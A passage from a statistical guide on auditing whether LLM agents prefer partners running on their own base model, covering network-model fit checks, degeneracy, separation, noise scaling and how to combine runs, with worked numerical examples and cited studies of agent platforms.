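number of actors × average number of ties × (number of waves − 1).

For 60 agents with five partners each, extending a run from three waves to nine would quadruple the information and halve the standard errors. Dividing the same run into more waves would add less information, because the agents would have made no new choices.

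### Agents that break the model's assumptions

Wang's baseline tests used the same formula to generate the data and to analyse them. Success in these tests shows that the software works and that the data set is large enough. The tests don't check whether the model would wrongly detect homophily in agents that follow a different rule, because they include no such agents.

Even a small mismatch can distort the estimates. When Stadtfeld and colleagues simulated all 120 people but fitted the model to only 60 of them, the average estimate for the effect of distance was −1.18 instead of −2.5. The estimate for homophily barely changed, at 1.55 instead of 1.5. An auditor with logs from only one team in a larger system faces the same kind of problem, and can't assume that the homophily estimate will always stay accurate.

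Daza and Kreuger (2021), in *Agent-Based Models for Assessing Complex Statistical Models*, built a separate simulation to test SAOM estimates of selection and influence. They found that very simple assumptions could produce data in which the selection estimates, including homophily, were highly sensitive to errors in the fitted model.

A good first test is to give the scripted agents memory, which a standard SAOM leaves out. Suppose a large pool is split evenly between two base models. Each agent ignores base models when choosing a partner. It returns to its last partner if the task succeeded and picks a new one at random if it failed. But tasks succeed 90% of the time between agents on the same model and 70% of the time otherwise, perhaps because agents on the same model format their messages alike. In the long run, 75% of delegations will be same-model. A conditional logit with only a same-model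 column would estimate that same-model candidates are three times as likely to be picked, a coefficient of 1.1, although the script gives base model zero weight. Adding a column for whether the sender's last task with the candidate succeeded should bring the same-model coefficient down to about zero.

Other scripts could have agents consider only the two best-rated candidates, make all their choices at once, or differ greatly in how readily they form ties. In each case the auditor sets the same-model weight to zero and counts how often the analysis detects homophily. A false-positive rate that stays near 5% across several such scripts is much better evidence that the method is reliable than the same rate on data simulated from the statistical model.

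### Why an instruction is not a known preference

Telling the LLM to slightly prefer partners on its own model would give the auditor nothing to compare the estimate with, because "slightly" has no numerical value. The agent may also not follow the instruction consistently, so its preference would not be known even though keeping the LLM may seem more realistic.

Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) showed how serious this could be with older models in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They asked agents running on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to reproduce a simple mathematical model of opinions, in which everyone moves to the average opinion of neighbours who already roughly agree with them. Because the formula gives the right answer at every step, they could count how often an agent ended up on the wrong side of the issue.

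In one set-up with 20 Llama 2 agents, the error rate was 11.8% of updates with the original prompts. Rewording one question without changing its meaning raised the rate to 44.0%, and asking for the opinion as a single score raised it to 49.3%. Wording affected this set-up the most of the four. In the least affected set-up, the same rewording raised the error rate only from 15.5% to 18.4%. Removing line breaks and apostrophes also changed the results.

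Ju and colleagues changed only the prompt that turned an agent's written opinion into a number in the versions that gave 44.0% and 49.3%, so the extra errors probably arose in converting the opinions, not in forming them. The experiment also did not involve choosing partners, and current models may be far less sensitive to wording. Even so, an auditor can't know in advance what weight a given instruction will produce.

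An instructed LLM is still useful as a rough check on the whole pipeline. If the auditor tells agents to choose partners that run on the same model as they do whenever possible, and the same-model coefficient does not rise sharply, something is wrong with the prompt, the log or the analysis.

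## Checking whether the fitted model reproduces the network

An audit of LLM agents can't compare the estimates with known preferences, as a recovery test does, but it can compare the fitted model with the observed network. If the model describes how the agents choose, networks simulated from it should resemble the observed one, even in features that the estimation did not deliberately match.

### Simulating and comparing

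The auditor simulates perhaps 1,000 networks from the fitted coefficients. A SAOM starts each simulation from the previous wave. The auditor then measures the same features in the simulated networks and the observed one, and checks whether the observed values lie within the simulated range. The usual features are:

- degree distribution: how many agents have no incoming ties, one, two and so on, with a separate count for outgoing ties;
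- edgewise shared partners: how many ties join agents with no partners in common, one, two and so on;
- geodesic distances: the number of steps on the shortest path between each pair of agents, with a separate category for pairs that no path connects;
- triad census: how often each of the 16 possible patterns of ties among three agents occurs.

Path lengths are a demanding check because they depend on the whole network. A model can roughly reproduce the connections around each agent and still produce one large connected group where the real network has several separate ones.

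ERGM users normally plot the results, with one panel for each feature. In *A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021), a red line shows the observed network and black boxplots show the simulated ones. Each box covers the middle half of the simulated values. If 12 of 60 agents in the observed network have no incoming ties, but nearly all the simulated networks have between 2 and 8 such agents, the line starts well above the leftmost box. This means the model spreads ties more evenly than the agents did.

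Simulated networks often differ slightly from the observed one. *A General Marked Point Process Framework For Self-Exciting Network Evolution* (2025) compared an observed network with 100 simulated ones. The simulations had too few nodes with one to three ties but otherwise fitted well. An auditor studying homophily could probably accept that gap, but it would matter more to an operator who wants to know how many agents get hardly any work.

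### One test for many counts

It is hard to judge a dozen boxes by eye, because the counts are correlated and a few will miss by chance. For SAOMs, Lospinoso and Snijders (2019), in *Goodness of fit for stochastic actor-oriented models*, combine the counts for a feature into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here a is the list of observed counts, μ is the list of their averages across the simulated networks, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances.

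Suppose the simulated networks have on average 6 agents that nobody chose and 4 "stars" with at least ten incoming ties. Both counts have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.6, because stars leave fewer ties for everyone else. The observed network has 9 unchosen agents and only 1 star. Each count is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is unremarkable. But many unchosen agents normally go with many stars, so the combination is odd. With two counts, the formula becomes

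D = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) = (2.25 + 2.70 + 2.25) / 0.64 = 11.25,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two deviations in standard deviations and r is the correlation. With 9 unchosen agents and 7 stars, D would be only 2.8.

The software also calculates D for every simulated network. The p-value is the share of simulated networks that lie further from the centre than the observed one. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the p-value would be about 0.004 for the first network and 0.25 for the second. A high p-value is desirable here, and Ripley and colleagues treat 0.05 as a rough benchmark. They also warn that a p-value of exactly 0 means the observed network lies further from the centre than all the simulated ones, possibly much further. *A Stein Goodness of fit Test for Exponential Random Graph Models* (2021) describes the same test for ERGMs.

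The auditor has to choose the range of tie counts to check. RSiena's default for degrees is 0 to 8, which Ripley and colleagues say is often inadequate, and which would miss the most popular agents on a platform. In *Goodness of fit testing in RSiena*, Snijders (2023) describes an emerging standard that published SAOMs should fit the degree distributions adequately, which in his experience is usually possible.

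If the audit has 20 runs, the auditor can compute a p-value for each and combine them with Fisher's method. The statistic is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values, and it follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom if the model is right. If every run has a p-value of 0.2, no single run is strong evidence of a poor fit, but together they give a statistic of 64.4 and a combined p-value just under 0.01. The auditor can also plot all the runs over the simulated networks, much as *Bayesian exponential random graph models for populations of networks* (2021) does, to see whether real runs differ from each other more than simulated ones do.

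### A failed fit and its repair

Lospinoso and Snijders worked through an example using three waves of friendships among 50 girls from the Scottish school data. They began with a model containing only outdegree and reciprocity, and added terms until the fit was acceptable.

| Change to the model | Reciprocity coefficient | p-value, triad census | p-value, path lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdegree and reciprocity only | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
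| Add a plain closure term | 2.46 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Add an effect of having many mutual friends | 3.61 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Add gwesp | 4.08 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Drop the plain closure term | 3.84 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Add a term for fully connected triads | 4.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The first model's simulated networks had far too many pairs two to five steps apart and too few pairs with no path between them. The girls actually formed more separate groups than the model produced. The first model already fit the degree distributions, with p-values of 0.50 and 0.52, so someone who checked only those would have stopped there.

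Adding gwesp improved the fit to path lengths but worsened the fit to the triad census, and it made the plain closure term redundant. Lospinoso and Snijders call the exercise extreme because they let the data choose the terms, and they advise against doing so without theory. An auditor has another reason to be cautious, because with enough terms to try, several models may pass, and it would be easy to settle on the one with the most convenient same-model coefficient. It's safer to fix the order in which terms may enter before looking at the results.

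The reciprocity coefficients in the first model (2.86) and the final model (4.19) do not measure the same thing. The final model also has a coefficient of −0.33 for the effect of mutual friends, which reduces the advantage of a mutual tie as a girl's list of friends grows. If we leave the triad terms aside, the advantage for a girl who already names three friends is 4.19 − 4 × 0.33 = 2.87, almost the same as in the first model.

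### Degeneracy

A plain count of triangles can make an ERGM degenerate, so that nearly all its simulated networks are almost empty or almost complete. Take 60 agents with two-way ties, an edges coefficient of −3 and a triangle coefficient of 0.2, which seems harmless:

- If 5% of pairs have ties, two agents share 0.15 partners on average (58 × 0.05²). The probability of a tie between them is about 5%, so the network stays sparse.
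- If 90% of pairs have ties, two agents share 47 partners. The probability is 99.8%, so the network fills up.

A network in between tends to slide towards one of the extremes.

A model can match the observed number of ties on average without producing any network that resembles the real one. Suppose that 300 of the 3,540 possible one-way ties exist among 60 agents. A model that produced a complete network 8.5% of the time and an empty one otherwise would also average about 300 ties. The auditor should therefore check the density of individual simulated networks. Forge, Sun and Kejriwal's automated search for ERGM terms, checks density before running the slower tests of fit.

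The remedy is to replace the triangle count with gwesp. With r set to 0.5, 47 shared partners would count as about 2, and the probability of the tie in the dense network would fall from 99.8% to 7%. If the estimation still does not converge, the model may lack a covariate for who could meet whom. Lospinoso and Snijders report that this omission can cause persistent convergence problems, for instance when pupils in different classrooms rarely meet. In an audit, the equivalent would be agents that never appeared on each other's candidate lists.

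### Which failures to expect from LLM agents

With so few fitted models of LLM agents to go by, most of what follows is an inference from how the agents behave.

| Problem | In the behaviour of LLM agents | In a fitted ERGM or SAOM of LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy | Does not apply | Inferred |
| Infinite estimates | Observed: some candidates never chosen | Inferred |
| Runs that split into opposites | Observed | Inferred |
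| Extreme hubs and odd triads | Observed on Moltbook | Inferred |
| Preferences that change over time | Observed | Observed on Chirper.ai |
| Ties that only accumulate | Observed | Observed on Chirper.ai |
| Memory of past dealings | Observed | Inferred |

### Choices that hardly vary

In Wang and colleagues' personality experiment, no host ever chose an agreeable or extraverted candidate. A conditional logit has no finite estimate for such a preference, a situation statisticians call separation. Suppose each list has six candidates who are identical except that one is agreeable, and nobody picks that one. With an agreeableness coefficient of 0, the model gives each recorded choice a probability of 16.7%. That probability rises to 19.5% at −2 and 19.97% at −5, and it keeps rising towards 20% as the coefficient falls further.

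Software that does not detect the problem stops at a large estimate, such as −15, with an enormous standard error. The effect is then not significant in the usual test, although it may be the strongest preference in the data. The same happens in an ERGM with a reciprocity term if the network has no mutual ties. RSiena stops the estimation by default when a coefficient passes 50. Ripley and colleagues regard this as a sign that the coefficient is diverging, since most estimates are below 20. They also expect problems if all or nearly all agents have the maximum number of partners.

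*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case nearly as extreme. Four agents, each running on a different model, answered hard science questions and could consult each other. GPT-5 chose the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. The estimate is finite because of the three exceptions, but it depends almost entirely on how many there were. The odds of choosing Qwen were 98 to 1, and they would have been 296 to 1 with only one exception.

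The simplest remedy is to report the count. If agents choose a type of candidate in none of 150 independent trials, its true share is probably below 2%. If the auditor needs a finite coefficient, penalised estimation can provide one by pulling extreme values towards zero. Better still, the auditor can change the lists of candidates. If agents always choose the candidate with the highest rating, the auditor can make all ratings equal to see what else affects their choices. Raising the model's sampling temperature would also produce more variation, but the auditor would then be studying a different system from the one the operator plans to release.

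### Runs that split into opposites

Choi and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment. One agent had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A or peer B. A answered correctly 60% of the time and B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and the prompt included a reminder that a rarely tried peer might be underexplored. Choi and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

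A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to less-tested options tried both peers for a while and then mostly used A, which is a sensible strategy. The LLMs instead tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds. In many runs they gave nearly all the questions to A, and in many others nearly all to B. This happened even when the two peers were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two LLMs, but still often settled on one peer too early.

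In a follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B and a larger gap between the peers (60% against 40%), the agent was still mostly using the worse peer at the end of 50% of runs, no better than chance. Putting the algorithm's formula in the prompt cut that share to 23.3%. When an external calculator computed the scores and the agent only had to act on them, the share fell to 0%. So the agent could use the scores but had trouble computing them.

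The experiment had only two peers, and newer models may explore better, but a similar pattern in an audit would be easy to misread. Suppose each run has 50 choices, and the agents choose A almost every time in half the runs and almost never in the other half. Across all runs, they choose A about half the time, so a conditional logit with no terms for history would estimate no preference between the peers. Networks or choices simulated from that model would give A between 18 and 32 of the 50 choices in about 95% of runs, but almost none of the real runs would fall in that range. An auditor who looked at a single run would make the opposite mistake and report a strong preference for one peer, based on a model that fit that run very well.

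The real runs pile up at two extremes here, so a model that failed to reproduce that split would be wrong. Simulated results that do reproduce it can look like degeneracy, because they pile up in the same way.

The model needs columns for the sender's past choices and for each peer's record as the sender has seen it. Adding runs helps much more than lengthening them, because an agent that has settled on its partners reveals little with each further choice. In the extreme case, 30 runs of 50 rounds provide closer to 30 independent observations than 1,500. The auditor can also have the program assign the first ten or so partners at random, then check whether the agents keep choosing those partners.

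### Hubs and missing triads on Moltbook

In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) studied a network of comments and replies with 17,417 agents and 161,320 ties. The most popular 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. To see what this inequality could explain, they rewired the ties at random while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing ties. In effect, they tested the fit of a very simple model in which only those numbers matter.

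The simple model reproduced the share of agents in the largest connected group but little else. The real network was more clustered than the rewired ones and divided more clearly into communities. But nearly every pattern of ties among three agents was rarer than in the rewired networks, and triples with no ties were more common.

These results are hard to reconcile. Packing ties into triangles leaves more triples empty and fewer half-connected, but it should also make closed triples more common, and Hou and Ji found that those were rarer too. Sampling may be part of the reason. Hou and Ji measured clustering on the whole network, ignoring the direction of ties, but counted triads in a random sample of 5,000 agents. If that sample missed a few large hubs that the rewired networks included, connected triples of almost every kind would seem too rare. Someone should repeat the count on the whole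 network before an auditor chooses model terms to match it.

The evidence for hubs is firmer. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, collected data on 39,924 Moltbook accounts. Half of the agents had received comments from six or fewer others, while the most popular had received comments from 1,031. A core of 0.9% of agents held a large share of the connections. One account wrote over 120,000 of the 1.54 million comments, or about 8%.

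An ERGM with the popularity term gwidegree would probably reproduce the largest hubs poorly, because the term hardly distinguishes an agent with 50 incoming ties from one with 1,000. In the plot, the observed line would continue far to the right of the last simulated box. The most informative remedy is to add a receiver term for whatever made the hubs visible, such as their position in the feed. In a SAOM with very uneven activity, Snijders suggests giving agents with more outgoing ties more opportunities to act. The auditor should also refit the model without the few most active accounts, since one faulty script could account for much of the result.

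### Changing preferences, accumulating ties and memory

The bias of Lee's simulated agents was still growing at turn 500, and the fitted coefficient for gender similarity on Chirper.ai changed sign during the year. A single coefficient covering all the data would describe an average that may not have held at any time. With at least three waves of data, RSiena can test whether a SAOM's coefficients differ between periods, and Snijders recommends doing this before testing the fit. If they differ, the auditor can add terms for the periods or fit each period separately.

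For logged choices, an auditor can check the fit with a running total. In a simple version, the auditor scores each choice 1 if the agent picked its own model and 0 if not, subtracts the probability the fitted model predicted, and adds up the results. Suppose the fitted model predicts 50% for each of 600 choices, but agents pick their own model 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second. The total climbs to 30 at the midpoint and returns to 0 at the end. If the preference had been constant, the total at the midpoint would usually be within about 12 of zero. *Goodness of fit of relational event models* (2024) develops formal tests of this kind, which use the largest deviation over the whole record and also work for features the fitted model left out.

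**A poor model looks good when the network only gains ties.** Suppose a wave has 1,000 ties, 950 of them carried over from the previous wave. If the simulation starts from the previous wave and can't drop ties, every simulated network will contain those 950 ties, whatever the simulated agents choose. Even a bad model will then reproduce the degree distribution fairly well. Comparing only the new ties avoids this problem.

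Auditors also cannot learn from such data why agents keep their partners, so the Chirper.ai study could model only new follows. If an auditor estimates separate effects for making and keeping ties, the standard errors will be very large, as Ripley and colleagues warn for networks where ties rarely end. The auditor should either model only the creation of ties or use a time window that lets old ones expire.

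The usual checks reveal little about memory because they look at one network at a time. Suppose agents drop partners that have failed them and never go back. The simulated agents in a SAOM have no memory, so they will sometimes choose those partners again. The auditor can count how many of the ties lost between the first and second waves return by the third, and compare this with the same count in the simulations. RSiena accepts custom statistics of this kind. If ties return more often in the simulations than in the data, the model needs a variable for each pair's history of failures. If they return less often, the real agents may be going back to familiar partners, and a count of past contacts would be the natural addition.

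### What a good fit does not show

The most worrying evidence for an audit of homophily comes from a simulation by Lospinoso and Snijders. They generated 250 networks of 50 actors for each of three effects: closure, popularity and a preference for partners from the same group. They set the strength of each effect so that a direct test would detect it roughly 80% of the time. Then they fitted a model with only outdegree and reciprocity, and checked its fit to the indegree and outdegree distributions, the triad census and path lengths.

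| Effect missing from the model | Share of networks in which the model passed all four checks |
|---|---|
| Popularity | 22% |
| Closure | 42% |
| Same-group preference | 92% |

Even a correct statistical model would sometimes fail one of four checks by chance, so the checks had almost no power to detect that homophily was missing. An auditor who left out the same-model term and saw a good fit would have learned almost nothing about whether agents prefer partners that run on the same AI model.

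Ripley and colleagues recommend also checking the number of ties for each combination of sender and receiver traits. With two base models, this check can't fail, because the edges, sender, receiver and similarity terms force all four counts to match. Five base models give 25 counts and only ten such terms, so the check can reveal a poor fit. An auditor with two models can divide the counts further, for example by type of task or by whether the ties are mutual.

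Conversely, a model can fit badly and still estimate one effect accurately. In the same simulations, the true reciprocity coefficient was 2.0. The middle 95% of estimates ran from 1.63 to 2.59 when the fitted model lacked closure, from 1.46 to 2.34 when it lacked popularity, and from 1.59 to 2.47 when it lacked same-group preference. Reciprocity may be unusually robust, so an auditor shouldn't assume the same of homophily. An auditor can check this with the scripted agents from the recovery test. If a script that produces the same kind of misfit leaves the same-model estimate unbiased, the misfit matters less.

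The p-values are also a bad way to rank models because, as Ceoldo and colleagues point out, a p-value can only reject a model, not show which of two is better. *Spectral goodness of fit for network models* (2014) gives an example in which the usual checks rejected two versions of an ERGM. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a simple random network, one version scored 0.24 and the other −0.01. An auditor can make a cruder comparison with the score in Forge, which is the largest gap, in standard deviations, between the observed network and the simulated average on any feature.

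Two models can also fit equally well but imply different causes. Sun and Kejriwal note that high clustering may come from triadic closure, shared interests or taking part in the same activity. Suppose one model attributes the clusters among agents to closure, another attributes them to a preference for the same base model, and both pass every check. More simulations from either model will not show which explanation is right. The auditor needs new choices from the agents, using the lists described earlier that vary base model and shared partners separately.

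## Comparing estimates across models, prompts and runs

An operator choosing between two base models may want to know which one makes agents more homophilous. Suppose the auditor gives both the same lists of candidates and estimates a same-model coefficient of 0.8 for agents on model A and 1.6 for agents on model B. The coefficient depends on both how strong the agents' preference is and how consistently they act on it, so B's agents may have the same preference as A's and only choose less randomly.

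### Preference and noise

The conditional logit can include the noise explicitly:

P(j) = exp(score of j / σ) / Σ exp(score of k / σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise, which is everything that affects the choice apart from the features in the model. The choices determine only the ratio of preference to noise, so the software sets σ to 1, and each coefficient it estimates is that ratio.

Take the four candidates from the earlier conditional logit example, where running on the sender's model adds 0.8 to a candidate's score and having chosen the sender adds 1.5. Halving the noise leaves these preferences alone but changes the choices:

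| Candidate | Same model as sender | Has chosen sender before | Probability, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | no | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| C2 | yes | no | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| C3 | no | yes | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| C4 | yes | yes | 56.4% | 79.3% |

An auditor who fitted a conditional logit to choices like those in the last column would get coefficients of 1.6 and 3.0. With LLM agents, the sampling temperature alone can cause a difference like this. If an agent names its partner in a single token without reasoning first, halving the temperature doubles every coefficient. Fitting both base models in one regression with separate same-model coefficients doesn't help, because the software still sets the same noise level for both.

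Ratios of coefficients partly solve this problem because noise divides every coefficient equally. The same-model coefficient is 53% of the reciprocity coefficient in both cases above. An auditor could likewise report the drop in rating that agents accept to get a partner on their own model. But the ratio is unstable when its denominator is near zero, and it also changes if the two base models value the denominator's feature differently. Gotthardt and Steglich note that no calculation on the fitted coefficients can fully separate preference from noise. Separating them requires a statistical model that estimates each group's noise, or a direct measure of preferences.

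### Marginal effects at one decision and over a period

Most operators care less about preferences than about what agents do, and marginal effects describe that directly. If a candidate's probability is p and a change in one feature adds Δ to its score, the probability rises by

p(1 − p)(exp(Δ) − 1) / (1 + p(exp(Δ) − 1)).

In the example above, halving the noise raises the marginal effect of sharing the sender's model from 20 percentage points to 36 for C4, but cuts it from 6.5 points to 3.1 for C2, which is then unlikely to be chosen whether or not it shares the model. An auditor comparing two base models therefore has to average each model's marginal effects over the same lists. If the averages still differ because one model's choices are noisier, Gotthardt and Steglich regard the difference as real, since noise weakens the influence of preferences on behaviour.

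In a SAOM, a marginal effect at one ministep says little about the network at the next wave. Gotthardt and Steglich therefore also follow a single tie through all of an agent's opportunities to act:

πₖ = (1 − πₖ₋₁)cₖ + πₖ₋₁(1 − dₖ)

- πₖ is the probability that the tie exists after the k-th opportunity.
- cₖ is the probability that the agent creates the tie if it is absent.
- dₖ is the probability that the agent drops the tie if it is present.

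Suppose an agent starts without a tie and has ten opportunities to change it. At each one, it has a 2% chance of creating the tie if it is absent and a 10% chance of dropping it if it is present. The probability that the tie exists at the end is 12.0%. If sharing a model doubles the odds of creating the tie and halves the odds of dropping it, that probability rises to 26.4%. The marginal effect of sharing a model is therefore 1.9 points at the first decision and 14.4 points over the period. This calculation changes one tie and keeps the rest of the network on its simulated path, so it leaves out any indirect effects through other ties.

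In the Scottish school data, reciprocity raised the probability of a friendship by 5.7 percentage points at one decision and 24.2 points over a period. Being of the same gender raised it by only 1.1 points at one decision, but that is an average over decisions that mostly concern friendships that don't yet exist. For existing friendships, the increase was 7.6 points. An auditor who reported only the overall average could miss that agents are slow to drop partners that run on the same model as they do.

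### When the model leaves something out

Auditors also compare estimates before and after adding or removing a term. If the same-model coefficient falls when they add reputation, they may conclude that reputation explained part of the homophily. Gotthardt and Steglich tested how far such comparisons can mislead. They simulated two waves of a network of 50 actors, with coefficients of −2.5 for outdegree, 2.0 for reciprocity and 0.5 for closure, and about seven opportunities to act per actor. They then fitted each simulated data set twice, with and without one of the effects used to generate it.

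In the first experiment, the omitted variable was a random number for each pair of actors, unrelated to everything else. In the second, it was homophily among actors in three random categories. The table shows how much the estimates changed after the omission.

| Estimate | Unrelated variable omitted (107 replications) | Homophily omitted (115 replications) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity coefficient | −22.6% | +12.6% |
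| Closure coefficient | −23.7% | −11.7% |
| Rate of opportunities | +42.9% | +43.3% |
| Reciprocity, marginal effect at one decision | −30.3% | +40.0% |
| Closure, marginal effect at one decision | −21.7% | −9.9% |
| Reciprocity, marginal effect over the period | +1.3% | +95.2% |
| Closure, marginal effect over the period | −3.5% | +20.3% |

In the first experiment, choices looked noisier without the variable, so the coefficients shrank. The simulated networks still had to match the observed amount of change, so the estimated number of opportunities rose from 6.9 to 9.9 per actor. Each decision had less effect but there were more of them, so the two changes almost cancelled out over the period. Gotthardt and Steglich have not proved that this happens in general.

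Marginal effects at a single decision shrank too. In yes-or-no regressions, they are usually more stable than coefficients because extra noise pushes probabilities towards 50%, where they respond most to a change in score. With many candidates, extra noise pushes probabilities towards an equal share for each candidate, which may be 1% or 2%, and probabilities that low respond little to a change in score.

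In the second experiment, which matters more for an audit, actors in the same category had often formed mutual ties. Without a homophily term, the model attributed many of these ties to reciprocity, so reciprocity's period-level effect nearly doubled. Period-level effects can therefore make estimates comparable when the missing variable is unrelated to the others, but they don't remove confounding. An auditor comparing two base models should include the same terms in the network model for both.

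### ERGMs, pooled networks and networks of different sizes

ERGMs have the same scaling problem. According to Gotthardt and Steglich, Duxbury (2023) showed that ERGM coefficients, including those for homophily, depend partly on unexplained variation, even when the omitted variables are unrelated to the included ones. Duxbury proposed marginal effects as a remedy and provides the R package ergMargins to compute them.

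Pooling several networks can be worse. Duxbury and Wertsching (2023) found that a coefficient pooled across networks with different amounts of noise can have the wrong sign. Suppose agents in one network have a same-model preference of 1.0 and noise of 2, and agents in another have a preference of −0.6 and noise of 0.5. Their average preference is 0.2, but the coefficients (preference divided by noise) are 0.5 and −1.2, which average −0.35. In the paper, calculating marginal effects within the pooled model substantially reduced this bias.

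Marginal effects suit features of agents or pairs, such as a shared base model, better than features of the network's structure. *Follow or Surpass?* (2026), a study of influence among jazz trumpet players, reports them for shared collaborators and similarity of sound. It omits them for the terms that capture unequal numbers of ties, because those statistics can't change while the rest of the network stays the same. Duxbury (2026) proposes measures that let the features connected to such a statistic change with it.

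Pool size also affects the coefficients. If each agent has five partners, the log-odds of a tie are −2.4 in a pool of 60 and −3.1 in a pool of 120, though the agents are equally sociable. *Adjusting for Network Size and Composition Effects in Exponential-Family Random Graph Models* (2010) deals with this problem. In a simulation, the auditor can avoid it by keeping the pool's size and mix of models the same.

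### Why the run is the unit of replication

Choices within a run are not independent. By a standard formula from survey research, if a run has m choices and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. With 600 choices and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is about 13, so the run provides about as much information as 46 independent choices. An auditor who ignored the correlation would report standard errors 3.6 times too small.

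*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* shows that an estimate from one run can be misleading. In a single run with Llama 4 Scout, pairs whose first messages expressed strong and similar emotions were 1.39 times as likely as the run's average pair to become lasting partners. Over ten runs, the ratio was 1.04, which is not distinguishable from 1.

Five runs may also be too few. In ten runs with Qwen3.5, the study's main model, 23 pairs became lasting partners in at least four runs. Assigning partners at random, while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners the same, would be expected to produce about 12 such pairs. In random subsets of five of these runs, the researchers usually could not detect this excess.

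Of the 37 measures compared across the ten runs, 32 were stable, meaning that their standard deviation between runs was less than 0.71 times their average. Regional homophily was among the exceptions, but its average was close to zero, so even a small spread would fail this test and the failure doesn't mean that homophily is especially erratic. For an effect that may be absent, the spread in percentage points is more informative than this ratio.

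There are three common ways to combine runs:

- If the runs have the same design and length, the auditor can estimate the effect in each one and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs.
- If some runs are much more informative than others, a random-effects meta-analysis gives each run a weight of 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is the run's own standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between runs.
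- If single runs have too few informative choices to analyse separately, a multilevel model fits them together and lets each run's coefficient vary around a common average.

Combining coefficients from several runs is reasonable for a single base model with fixed settings, because the noise should be similar in every run. Marginal effects are safer for comparing base models.

### Base model, persona and prompt

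A difference between base models may come from the personas assigned to them. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the effects of model and persona in 214 runs of a simulated social network. They took personas from real Moltbook agents and rotated them among five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, so the same persona ran on different models in different runs. The prompts never mentioned an agent's base model. Within each run, they counted the comments that one model's agents made to another's and compared this count with the number expected under random mixing.

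Posts by gpt-oss-20b agents drew more comments than expected, and posts by Magistral-Small agents drew fewer. In runs with two models, gpt-oss agents commented on one another's posts 34% more than expected, but agents on the other four models also commented on gpt-oss posts 16% to 42% more than expected. Most of the apparent homophily among gpt-oss agents was therefore probably a general attraction to gpt-oss posts.

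The base model explained 10% of the variation in comments per post in runs with two models and 32% in runs with four, while the share explained by persona fell from 9% to 6%. The four-model runs all used the same four models and only two random seeds, so the increase may partly reflect the choice of models.

Platform rules could reverse the result. The program normally limited the share of posts that any one model's agents could write. When Roytburg and Ippolito switched this limit off, GLM-4 agents wrote about three quarters or more of the posts. In a mixture of three models, gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than expected to receiving 52% fewer. This check used a single random seed, but the reversal is large enough that an auditor should repeat any comparison of models under more than one set of platform rules.

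In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations and randomised seven settings, including base model, population size and whether agents saw their own earlier survey answers. Base model had the largest influence on how agreement among agents changed, but it explained only 9% of the variation.

The difference between the models depended on whether the prompt showed agents their earlier answers. Without those answers, the consensus score fell by 0.107 with Qwen2.5 and 0.095 with Minitaur, a model based on Llama. With them, it fell by 0.004 with Qwen2.5 and still by 0.095 with Minitaur. Someone who tested only the first prompt would conclude that the two models behave alike and miss the large difference under the second.

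Showing agents their answers made those who changed their minds more likely to join the majority in populations of 1,024 or more, but had no clear effect in populations of 64 or 256. The study measured opinions and writing style, not choices of partner, and mostly used small models fine-tuned on social media posts. Its results are still a good reason to test each base model with several prompts and include an interaction between model and prompt in the analysis.

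### Predicting a run that the model has not seen

An auditor can also fit the statistical model to all runs but one and predict the choices in the one left out. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* did this for lasting partnerships, leaving out each of ten runs in turn. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a pair that became lasting partners above a pair that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

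| Information about each pair | Average AUC in the unseen run |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two personas | 0.55 |
| How active both agents were before they met | 0.55 |
| Emotions and traits expressed at first contact | 0.65 |
| How much they talked at first contact, and earlier activity | 0.75 |
| Everything together | 0.76 |

Emotional expression predicted partnerships better than persona did, but it added almost nothing once the model included how much the two agents had talked. An auditor could similarly check whether the same-model term improves predictions in unseen runs. A small improvement would not rule out homophily, since a real but slight preference changes few individual choices. Because all ten runs used the same fifty personas, the test shows only that a pattern recurs among the same agents. To test whether it holds for new agents, the auditor would have to hold out personas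 as well as runs.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests models A and B in ten runs each, with 600 choices per run. Each list has six candidates, three with a "top rated" badge, and the program assigns the model labels at random. Run 1 for A uses the same tasks, personas and lists as run 1 for B, and so on, so the auditor can compare the runs in pairs.

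| Average coefficient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Badge | 1.64 | 1.10 |

A's same-model coefficient is about 50% larger than the other model's, but so is its badge coefficient. The simplest explanation is that both models give a shared base model half as much weight as a badge, and that A's choices are less random. The auditor therefore has no evidence that A gives more weight to a shared base model relative to other attributes.

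The operator may still want to know which model's agents favour their own kind more in practice. For each run, the auditor calculates the average marginal effect of a same-model label, in percentage points:

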